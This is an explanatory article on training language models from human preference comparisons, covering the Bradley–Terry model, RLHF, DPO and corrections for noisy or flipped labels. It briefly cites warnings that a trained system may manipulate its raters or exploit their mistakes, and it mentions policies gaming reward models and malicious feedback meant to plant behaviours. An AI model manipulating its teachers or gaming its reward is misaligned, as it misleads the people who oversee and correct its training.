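# Learning human preferences from noisy, delayed and adversarial feedback

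## How models learn from human preferences, and what they assume about the feedback

Learning from human preferences means training an AI system on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers apply it mostly to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions, or to answer them truthfully. Further training has to supply those habits, but for much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a good condolence letter, nobody can write down a formula or test for success. People can usually say which of two letters they would rather send, though. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives as a core intuition for why the method works that telling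 a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, adjusting its behavior to collect more reward. When the reward comes from human judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two papers from 2011 that independently proposed inferring a learner's goal from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The best-known early success of RLHF came in 2022, when OpenAI applied it to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model)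 to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### From a rater's choice to a score

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Suppose a rater sees both answers and picks the shorter one. The prompt, the two answers and that choice make up a preference pair, the basic unit of data for training models on human preferences.

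Developers collect preferences in different ways. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, told them to infer what the user had wanted, and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. In Anthropic's early research interface, raters compared two answers on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Lambert notes that developers reduce these judgments to a winner and a loser before training, which discards most of this detail.

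The next step needs a theory of how choices relate to quality. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

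σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the short necklace answer has a reward of 2 and the long one a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the short answer wins 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so the scores have no natural zero. OpenAI chose one by shifting all the scores so that answers written by its labelers averaged zero.

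Nobody can observe the hidden rewards, so developers train a second model to estimate them. This reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. For a prompt x with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training minimizes the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is small when the model scores the winner well above the loser. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The strength of this push equals the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. Before training, the gap between the scores is about 0 and the push is 0.5. Once the model rates the short answer 3 points higher, another vote for it gives a push of only 0.05, while a vote for the long answer gives a push of 0.95 in the other direction, about twenty times as strong. A mistaken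 label therefore does the most damage on pairs that the model already ranks correctly with high confidence.

InstructGPT's reward models were useful but rough predictors of labelers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the held-out group.

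### From the score to a changed model

The reward model then trains the policy, which is the language model that users will eventually talk to. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT went through this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, which is the great economy of the method: a limited stock of human choices can grade an unlimited number of new answers. The quantity to maximize is

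$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. It is the average, over answers the policy now writes, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The penalty is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy drifts, and β sets its weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. OpenAI added it to limit over-optimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising after true quality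 stops improving.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the two necklace answers began equally likely and their reward gap is 1. With β at 1, the trained policy favors the short answer 73 to 27, the same as the split among raters. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost never gives the long answer, even though 27% of raters preferred it.

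Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues ran the exact solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy: it equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between two answers to the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

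$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(c_w - c_l)\big)$$

Here $c_w$ is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the preferred answer, which measures how much more probable training has made it, and $c_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer.

DPO uses the necklace pair to update the policy directly. One step makes the 53-word answer more probable and the 356-word answer less probable, and the step shrinks as the model comes to rank the pair as the rater did. A version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the usual form of RLHF on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

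DPO is simpler to run, but it makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption and is just as vulnerable to bad labels. It also has no separate reward model, so developers can't evaluate one in isolation before training a policy on it. Kaufmann and colleagues count that evaluation among the benefits of a separate reward model.

### What the pipeline takes for granted

Both methods add up the loss over pairs as if each pair were independent evidence, but the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine answers all come from one person in one sitting. When OpenAI shuffled such pairs together with all the others, the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the peculiarities of its examples at the expense of patterns that carry over to new ones. Processing all the pairs from a ranking together fixed the overfitting, but those pairs still reflected only one person's opinion.

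The formula also assumes that raters are inconsistent only through random variation around a fixed gap in reward. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists ways in which real preferences break this assumption: they drift during and after labeling, they depend on how the interface frames the choice, and on complex questions they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. For some questions, annotators may have no stable preference to recover. Consistent bias is a different problem. If raters favor confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, the loss cannot separate that bias from quality, and confidence becomes part of the reward.

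A label is also limited by what the rater knows about the answer's consequences. The raters who judged the necklace advice didn't see how the recipient reacted to the gift. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this limit when they asked labelers to mark answers as potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text, and instead asked about narrower things that a rater could see on the page, such as sexual or violent content.

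The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that raters are sincere. It treats a choice as evidence of what the rater likes, which fails if the rater has some aim other than reporting that preference. Training can make raters less reliable too. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work warning that a system may gain by manipulating its human teachers into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, or by exploiting mistakes in their judgment.

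Finally, the reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, from a policy that changes with every training step. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The KL penalty limits the shift by keeping the policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Developers also collect new comparisons on the current model's answers to keep the reward model's training data up to date. Lambert mentions 14 stages of such collection for Meta's Llama 2, and adds that the need for this kind of data is not well documented.

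### How often raters agree

The people who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points). A second group, who had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues compare these rates with the 73% agreement among researchers on an earlier summarization project.

Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. In MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, raters made conflicting choices on 39% of pairs, even after excluding pairs on which everyone saw a tie or a slight difference. In HelpSteer2, which had three to five raters, they did so on 24%. These percentages count any split within a group, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, which describe two raters at a time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement,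 was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

A 73% agreement rate between raters does not imply a 27% error rate, even if Bradley–Terry were exactly true. For a pair with a reward gap of 1, two sincere, attentive raters each have a 73% chance of choosing the better answer, so they make the same choice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Conversely, if all pairs were alike, 73% agreement would mean that each rater sides with the majority about 84% of the time. That could result from careless clicking on questions with an obvious answer or from careful people having different tastes, and the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

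Zhang and colleagues went through about 300 disagreements between raters by hand and found that over 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. The necklace question is one of their examples of a split over length. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters catch and others miss, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. The sample is small, and the researchers agreed only moderately among themselves about the causes (a kappa of about 0.6), but the gap between taste and error is large enough that these limitations don't overturn it. Reward models predicted nearly as clear a winner on pairs that had divided the raters as on pairs that had not, even when training included every individual vote.

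Whether a minority vote counts as noise depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles. Some raters stand in for the developers, applying the developers' standards to more cases than the developers have time for. Disagreement among these raters is noise, and the developers may overrule it. Other raters provide evidence, for example about what a community finds offensive. A 60–40 split is then itself the finding, and taking the majority vote discards that information. A representative group of raters might also have some authority to decide how a system should behave, much as a jury or legislature does, in which case there is no independent correct answer for the minority to have got wrong. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which accompanied the release of InstructGPT, concedes a version of this point, saying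 that the average labeler's preference is often the wrong target, for instance when text disproportionately affects a minority group.

High agreement proves little either. Raters who all fall for the same surface feature will agree with one another perfectly well.

### Five kinds of faulty feedback

Some feedback really is faulty, and the remedy depends on how.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Everyday example | Does more of the same data cure it? |
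|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A slip without any pattern reverses the judgment | A shopper means to tap four stars and taps two | Yes, mostly |
| Delayed | The judgment comes before the consequences | A patient rates a doctor on leaving the clinic, before the treatment has had time to work | No |
| Biased | Judgments lean in one direction | Guests rate a wine higher after seeing its price | No |
| Strategic | A rater misreports to pull the result toward their own taste | A film-club member gives a three-star film one star so that a favorite will win | No, though it dilutes each rater's pull |
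| Malicious | Someone sends false feedback to do damage or to plant a behavior | A restaurant owner posts fake one-star reviews of the place across the street | Only if honest reviews outgrow the fake ones |

If each rater independently has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong answer by accident, one rater is right 80% of the time, a majority of five 94% of the time, and a majority of eleven 99% of the time. If a shared bias instead leads each rater to choose the worse answer 60% of the time, one rater is right 40% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25% of the time. More data makes the model more confident in whichever answer the raters tend to choose, even if it is wrong. When the errors are purely random, more data recovers the correct order of the answers, but the learned gap between them stays too small unless training corrects for the flip rate, which is the chance that a recorded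 label is the reverse of the true one.

When feedback is delayed, one rating taken a month after the treatment can be more useful than a thousand taken at the clinic door. The film-club member and the restaurant owner both lie, but they call for different defenses. The club member has a real opinion and might report it honestly if the voting rules gave no advantage to exaggeration. The restaurant owner's fake reviews contain no opinion of the food, so the only options are to find them or to limit any one source's influence.

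### Where human preferences still enter training

Much of the reward used to train models in 2026 comes from sources other than human preferences, such as programs that run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with the known one. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on rewards of this type, or on rubrics (checklists of grading criteria), as a standard stage of training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), about another NVIDIA model, reports one large stage of training with verifiable rewards on tasks ranging from math and code to chat and safety.

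Human comparisons are still used, often indirectly, for qualities that no program can check. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps a separate RLHF stage, in which a large language model compares the policy's answers with one another. The data for that stage include HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and choices that members of the public made on the comparison site Arena. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses this kind of judge rather than a plain Bradley–Terry scorer, on the grounds that it handles unfamiliar answers better and is harder for the policy to game. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses preference pairs to train both a model that writes rubrics and a model that grades by them. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses no newly collected labels. It takes prompts from an older human-preference dataset, leaves that dataset's labels out of the training and scores answers with a publicly available reward model. Any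 human judgment in the reward therefore comes from that model, along with its faults.

There is some evidence that comparisons still capture things that checklists miss. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practicing lawyers judge AI-written legal work deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Choosing between pairs recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for scoring by rubric, and took less than half the time. The researchers set this order by varying their prompts and tested only 30 tasks in one profession, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other work.

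The leading companies say less about their methods, but they still collect human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among crowd workers' tasks for improving its models, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model includes preference data from reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, academic studies find that AI-generated preferences perform about as well as human ones, yet frontier labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. The labs have not disclosed how much human and AI-generated preference data goes into their newest models.

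## Preference labels flipped at random

A rater who accidentally clicks the wrong answer reverses the preference label. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) analyze how such errors affect a language model trained by DPO and how to correct for them. They assume that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, whatever the prompt and answers, and that this flip rate is known and below one half.

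### A smaller gap in the same direction

Let p be the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The dataset records a win for A in two cases: the rater preferred A and the label is right, or the rater preferred B and the label flipped. The observed rate is therefore

$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon = p(1-2\varepsilon)+\varepsilon$$

If 90% of raters prefer A and a fifth of the labels flip, 72% of all labels correctly favor A and another 2% favor A because they flipped, so A wins 74% of the comparisons.

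Plain DPO treats the observed 74% as the true preference rate. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that the reward gap that minimizes its loss on a pair is the logarithm of the observed odds, ln(q/(1−q)). With clean labels that would be ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. With a fifth of them flipped it is ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The model underestimates how much better A is but still ranks it first. The ranking stays correct whenever ε is below one half, because the formula for q rearranges to q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so the observed majority favors the same response as the true majority.

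Random flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so multiplying all the learned gaps by a constant would not repair them. At the same 20% flip rate, the gap for a near-tie with p = 0.55 falls from 0.20 to 0.12, while the gap for a near-unanimous pair with p = 0.99 falls from 4.60 to 1.35. No observed rate can exceed 1 − ε, here 80%, so no learned gap can exceed 1.39 however many labels come in.

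The loss may hardly matter for the finished policy if β is small. With β at 0.1, the odds in favor of A are still about 35,000 to 1. With β at 1, however, the policy favors A 74 to 26 instead of 90 to 10, which users would notice.

All this assumes that each pair has enough votes for the observed rate to settle at 74%. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the model has to average out the flips across similar pairs.

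### Two corrected losses

Both standard corrections combine the DPO loss on the recorded label with the loss on its opposite. Write ℓ(w, l) for the DPO loss when w is the recorded winner and l the loser. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing, an older technique that replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one:

$$\ell_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w)$$

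This loss moves the target toward one half by the same formula that the flips follow, as if the labels had flipped a second time, so it does not recover the true preference. The target falls from 0.74 to 0.74 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.644, and the learned gap falls to 0.59, about a quarter of the true one. Smoothing helps instead by stopping the model from becoming ever more certain because of a single label.

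Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO changes the plus sign to a minus and rescales:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Subtracting the opposite loss makes the errors cancel on average. Suppose A is the true winner. With probability 1 − ε the label is right, and the numerator is (1−ε)ℓ(A,B) − εℓ(B,A). With probability ε the label is backwards, and the two losses are swapped. In the average, the coefficient of ℓ(B,A) is −ε(1−ε) + ε(1−ε) = 0. The coefficient of ℓ(A,B) is (1−ε)² − ε², which equals the denominator, 1 − 2ε. Dividing by it leaves the loss on the clean label. In the example, the target becomes (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, and the gap returns to 2.20.

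Robust DPO's correction increases variance. If a recorded vote for A scores 1 and a vote for B scores 0, the method in effect replaces these scores with (1−ε)/(1−2ε) and −ε/(1−2ε), or 1.33 and −0.33 in the example. The new scores average 0.9, as they should, but dividing by 1−2ε divides the variance of the noisy label by (1−2ε)², raising it from 0.19 to 0.53. A clean label has a variance of 0.09, so this pair needs about six times as many votes as it would with clean labels for the same precision. About three quarters of the increase from 0.09 to 0.53 comes from the division, and the rest comes from the flips themselves.

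Chowdhury and colleagues prove a general version for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, provided that the reference policy's answers cover those features well. Robust DPO then needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels. The multiplier is 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2, 25 at 0.4 and 100 at 0.45. At a flip rate of one half, the correction divides by zero, and no other formula could recover the preferences, because each label is equally likely to favor either answer whatever people prefer.

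Their main experiment trained GPT-2 Large, a small older language model, to write positive completions of movie reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the researchers flipped each preference label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 training steps, plain DPO earned an average reward of 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. When they applied the same corrections to a reward model for RLHF, the average rewards were 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with debiasing. Smoothing therefore hurt DPO but helped RLHF. The test favored robust DPO because the noise matched its assumptions exactly.

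### How much noise plain DPO can absorb

If flips leave the order of the answers intact, a developer who only needs that order might not need to correct for them. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove when this holds for DPO and two closely related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively.

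Im and Li analyze two kinds of noise. In the mislabeling model, each label flips with probability ε. In the uncertainty model, the rater picks the better answer with probability σ((r_w − r_l)/ω), where r_w and r_l are the true rewards of the better and worse answers. Raising ω brings every choice closer to a coin toss, and errors are most common when the two rewards are close. Im and Li show that their result for the mislabeling model also holds for the uncertainty model, with adjustments that become negligible in models as large as those in use.

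The quantity they bound is the risk: the chance that the trained model ranks a new pair the wrong way round, judged by clean labels. It depends on how the model represents prompts internally. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of d dimensions. Im and Li assume that these arrows form two clusters, one for prompts where the first of two possible answers is right and one for prompts where the second is. Each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve for directions. Its tightness is γ, and a larger γ means a tighter cluster. With N training examples, the theorem states that if

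$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

then, for some constant c,

$$\text{risk} \le c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

The second bound does not contain ε, so flips below the threshold leave the guarantee unchanged, and the guaranteed risk can be close to zero in a model with thousands of dimensions. More data moves the threshold toward one half. One of the lemmas behind the theorem has 3/2 as the constant hidden in the O. With that constant, the threshold for 10,000 examples would be a flip rate of about 0.41 when γ is 2, but only 0.27 when γ is 0.5. For loose clusters, the data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1−2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. The 1/(1−2ε)² factor is the same penalty that Chowdhury and colleagues found for robust DPO, so leaving the loss uncorrected does not avoid it.

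The guarantee no longer holds when the flip rate is near one half. Im and Li show that the expected risk in this range rises almost linearly to 50%.

The theorem requires at least 25 examples, at least 64 dimensions and a sufficiently wide angle between the clusters. It holds with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), which is over 99.9% for 10,000 examples. Training must also stop early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. This is realistic for language models, which developers usually train for only one or two passes over preference data, but the theorem doesn't cover a model that trains long enough to memorize the flipped labels. The theorem also assumes that the clean labels depend only on the cluster, which excludes the sincere disagreement that makes p equal 0.9 instead of 1.

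Im and Li checked the geometry of the internal vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The vectors' lengths varied by less than 1%, and their average cosine similarity to the center of their cluster was 0.96, where 1 would mean identical directions. They then trained all of the model's weights on two sets of statements from an Anthropic collection. One set was about a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other was about a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that cannot communicate. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. For each setting, they trained for two passes over 90% of the data, tested on the remaining 10% and averaged ten runs.

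The distance between the two cluster centers was 5.1 for the safety-precautions statements and 18.3 for the acausal-trade ones. As the theory predicts, accuracy on the acausal-trade statements stayed near its clean level up to a higher flip rate, while accuracy on the safety-precautions statements began to fall linearly at a much lower one. Results also depended on the model. Accuracy held up best in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, where the distances were 7.2 and 19.5, and worst in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, where they were 3.3 and 10.3. Im and Li suggest that developers measure this distance before training and use a noise-correcting method if it is small.

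That advice is easy to follow, but the evidence for it comes from a simple task. The answers were at most six tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and each set tested a single behavior. Comparisons between long answers that differ in accuracy, tone and length are unlikely to form such tidy clusters.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how often a trained model's writing beats that of the model it started from. This win rate is closer to what users see. They used DPO to train a model with 770 million parameters on summaries and dialogue, and used a second model with 11 billion parameters as the source of true preferences, both for labeling the pairs and for scoring the results. According to their abstract, 10 more percentage points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. That applies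 only to flip rates above 40%, a limit that later papers omit when they repeat the figure. Below 30%, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45%, and training did harm only at 50%.

The two studies therefore agree better than their summaries suggest, because both found a gentle decline followed by a steep one as the flip rate rose. The factor 1 − 2ε helps explain this pattern, since raising the flip rate from zero to 10% removes a fifth of the signal, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all that is left.

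Gao and colleagues also tested two remedies that developers often try first. A stronger KL penalty didn't help and sometimes hurt, which makes sense because flips already make the learned preferences too weak and the penalty weakens them further. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorization, clearly worsened the results. Filtering out pairs with a small reward gap improved the results when errors were concentrated among close calls, even though it removed more than half the data. It did nothing when flips were purely random, because clear pairs were as likely to be mislabeled as close ones. This filtering also relied on the true judge's scores, which no developer has.

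### Labels that flip more often on some pairs

Real labeling errors are probably not uniform. A rater tires on long answers, or clicks the left-hand button when bored. Qu and colleagues model flips with two rates, one for true preferences for A and one for true preferences for B. Unequal rates can reverse the learned ranking of the answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 30% of their votes flip, while only 10% of the votes for B do. The observed rate for A is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, so a model trained on these votes learns that B is better, and more data makes it more confident in that error.

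Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as rare outliers. Their method, R³M, gives every training pair i its own correction term δᵢ, so that the probability of the recorded choice becomes σ(r_w − r_l + δᵢ). Left free, these terms could explain away the whole dataset, so the loss adds a charge of λ|δᵢ| for each, which keeps most of them at zero. For a given reward gap the best correction has an exact formula:

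$$\delta_i = \max\{\ln(1/\lambda - 1) - (r_w - r_l),\ 0\}$$

With λ at 0.3, a pair whose recorded winner already leads by 0.85 or more gets no correction and trains as usual. On any other pair, the correction adds enough to bring the lead to 0.85, and the push on the model equals λ. A label that contradicts a confident model would normally push with a strength near 1, but with the correction its strength is only 0.3.

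The accompanying theorem makes no assumption about how the bad labels arose, so they could include deliberate flips. But its error bound has a term for the fraction of labels that are bad, and that term disappears only if the fraction approaches zero as the dataset grows, which it does not at a constant 20% flip rate.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead try to predict which labels are wrong. Their FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO) estimates a flip rate εₓ for each pair from the lengths of the answers, how probable the model finds them and the reward gap between them. It then puts that rate into the formula for q and maximizes the likelihood of the recorded label:

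$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p_\theta + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

Here p_θ is the probability of the recorded choice implied by the policy being trained. Training alternates between the policy and the flip estimator. If εₓ exceeds one half, the model learns the opposite of the label. Xu and colleagues prove that with correct flip rates, the same policy minimizes this loss and the DPO loss on clean labels, but the method has to estimate those rates.

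These methods differ in how strongly a single label pushes the model. The table assumes a flip rate of 0.2 and a λ of 0.3. A negative number means the step goes against the recorded label.

| Method | Model gives the recorded choice 95% | 50% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Robust DPO | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.28 |
| R³M | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
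| FA-DPO | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Robust DPO updates the model more strongly on every label than the other methods do, whether the label is correct or flipped, and relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones. R³M and FA-DPO give less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. This protects against flipped labels, but it also slows learning from correct labels that the model rates as unlikely.

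Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on three simulated robots with three kinds of noise: choices that were random on close calls, choices that overweighted the last moments of a clip, and errors on the clearest pairs. R³M beat ordinary reward learning in 26 of 27 settings. With a moderate level of the first kind of noise, a simulated four-legged robot reached 85% of the score it would get from the true reward, compared with 67% under ordinary reward learning. On language tasks with Llama-2 7B and no added noise, the DPO version of R³M raised the win rate over the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. Each task used only 800 prompts, so chance could account for part of these gains. A simpler method, which trains once, discards the pairs whose labels the model gives low probability, and trains again, did just as well on summaries (62.6%) but takes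 twice as much computing.

FA-DPO's reported gains are far larger. Xu and colleagues built a random rule that computed a flip probability from features of each pair, then reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. They tuned the rule to flip between 10% and 40% of the data. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-scored answers, and tested it on clean labels. With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO ranked 51.9% of pairs correctly and FA-DPO ranked 70.8% correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 65.0% and 78.9%, and the win rate over the starting model rose from 56.1% with plain DPO to 68.5% with FA-DPO.

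These results are more informative about predictable flips than about random ones. FA-DPO's accuracy on Pythia-1B was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, which would be unlikely if the flips destroyed information. The flips followed a rule, and FA-DPO fits a rule of the same mathematical form, although the researchers made the fit harder by giving it only the lengths of the answers. Accidental flips have no such pattern, and on real data a pattern in the labels could just as well reflect a genuine preference for shorter answers.

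*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model being trained to estimate whether each label is correct. At every step its method, posterior label correction, measures how strongly the policy favors the recorded winner and compares that with a running average over recent pairs. A pair well above the average counts mostly as clean, one well below it mostly as flipped, and one close to it partly as a tie. The loss is a weighted mixture of ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed and a penalty on strongly favoring either response. Training starts with plain DPO because an untrained model's preferences provide no useful evidence about the labels. The corrections then phase in and are strongest on pairs where one of the three categories clearly outweighs the others.

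Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. That second method is called rDPO, but Cho and colleagues credit it to a different paper from Chowdhury and colleagues', so it may not be robust DPO. On UltraFeedback without added noise, PLC-DPO led ROPO, which alternates noise-tolerant training with filtering, by only 60.7% to 59.6%.

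Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with between 5% and 30% of labels flipped at random. With 30% flipped, PLC-DPO still beat a DPO model trained on the original labels 61.9% of the time, compared with 56.9% for ROPO. But the benchmark has only 80 prompts, and PLC-DPO scored higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%, so differences of a few points mean little.

The method is only roughly accurate at identifying individual flipped labels. As the share of deliberately flipped labels rose from 5% to 30%, the average weight on "flipped" rose from 0.27 to 0.47. The starting weight was far too high, even allowing for errors already in the data. One likely reason is that the method compares each pair with the average, and a pair can fall well below it even though the model mildly agrees with the label. With 20% of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped pair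 got a higher "flipped" weight than a randomly chosen correct one 73% of the time. Reversing labels still improved results. Without it, the average win rate on four benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 51.6%, whereas dropping the tie category lowered it by less than two points. Removing the gradual start and the confidence weighting caused the largest drop, to 48.9%. This fits a danger that the researchers acknowledge, which is that a model that corrects its own labels can end up confirming its early mistakes.

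### Where the flip rate comes from

Most of these methods need the flip rate or a proxy for it, which datasets do not include. Gao and colleagues collected published error rates of 19–37% for human raters, but those rates measure disagreement with a reference judgment, and much disagreement between raters is a matter of taste. Agreement between raters does give an upper bound on the flip rate. If flips occur independently for each rater at the same rate ε, two raters can agree at most 1 − 2ε(1−ε) of the time, because differences in taste only lower agreement. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers therefore implies a flip rate of no more than about 16%.

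Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε by trial on Anthropic's dialogue data, whose true flip rate is unknown. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. With ε = 0.1, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7b's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. On the same family of data, R³M marked 1.2% of pairs as outliers, and Im and Li cite an estimate of 25–30% noise. These numbers can't all measure the same thing. R³M's count depends on λ, for instance, and the ε that trains the best model need not be the true flip rate.

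A more direct way to measure labeling errors is to include questions with indisputable answers and count the wrong responses, although raters may make fewer mistakes on easy questions than on hard ones. *RE-PO* (2026) estimates reliability from the preference data itself. Its method alternates between training the model and computing the probability that each label is correct. In theory, it recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The paper reports gains of up to 7.0% on a standard chatbot benchmark, but in Cho and colleagues' wider comparison, the method averaged slightly below plain DPO.

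No method can determine the flip rate from the labels on a single pair. An observed rate of 74% fits a true preference of 90% with a flip rate of 0.2 as well as it fits a true preference of 74% with no flips. A wrong guess about the flip rate causes a larger error in one direction than in the other. The table shows the preference that robust DPO infers from the 74% when the true flip rate is 0.2.

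| Assumed flip rate | Inferred preference for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3.89 |
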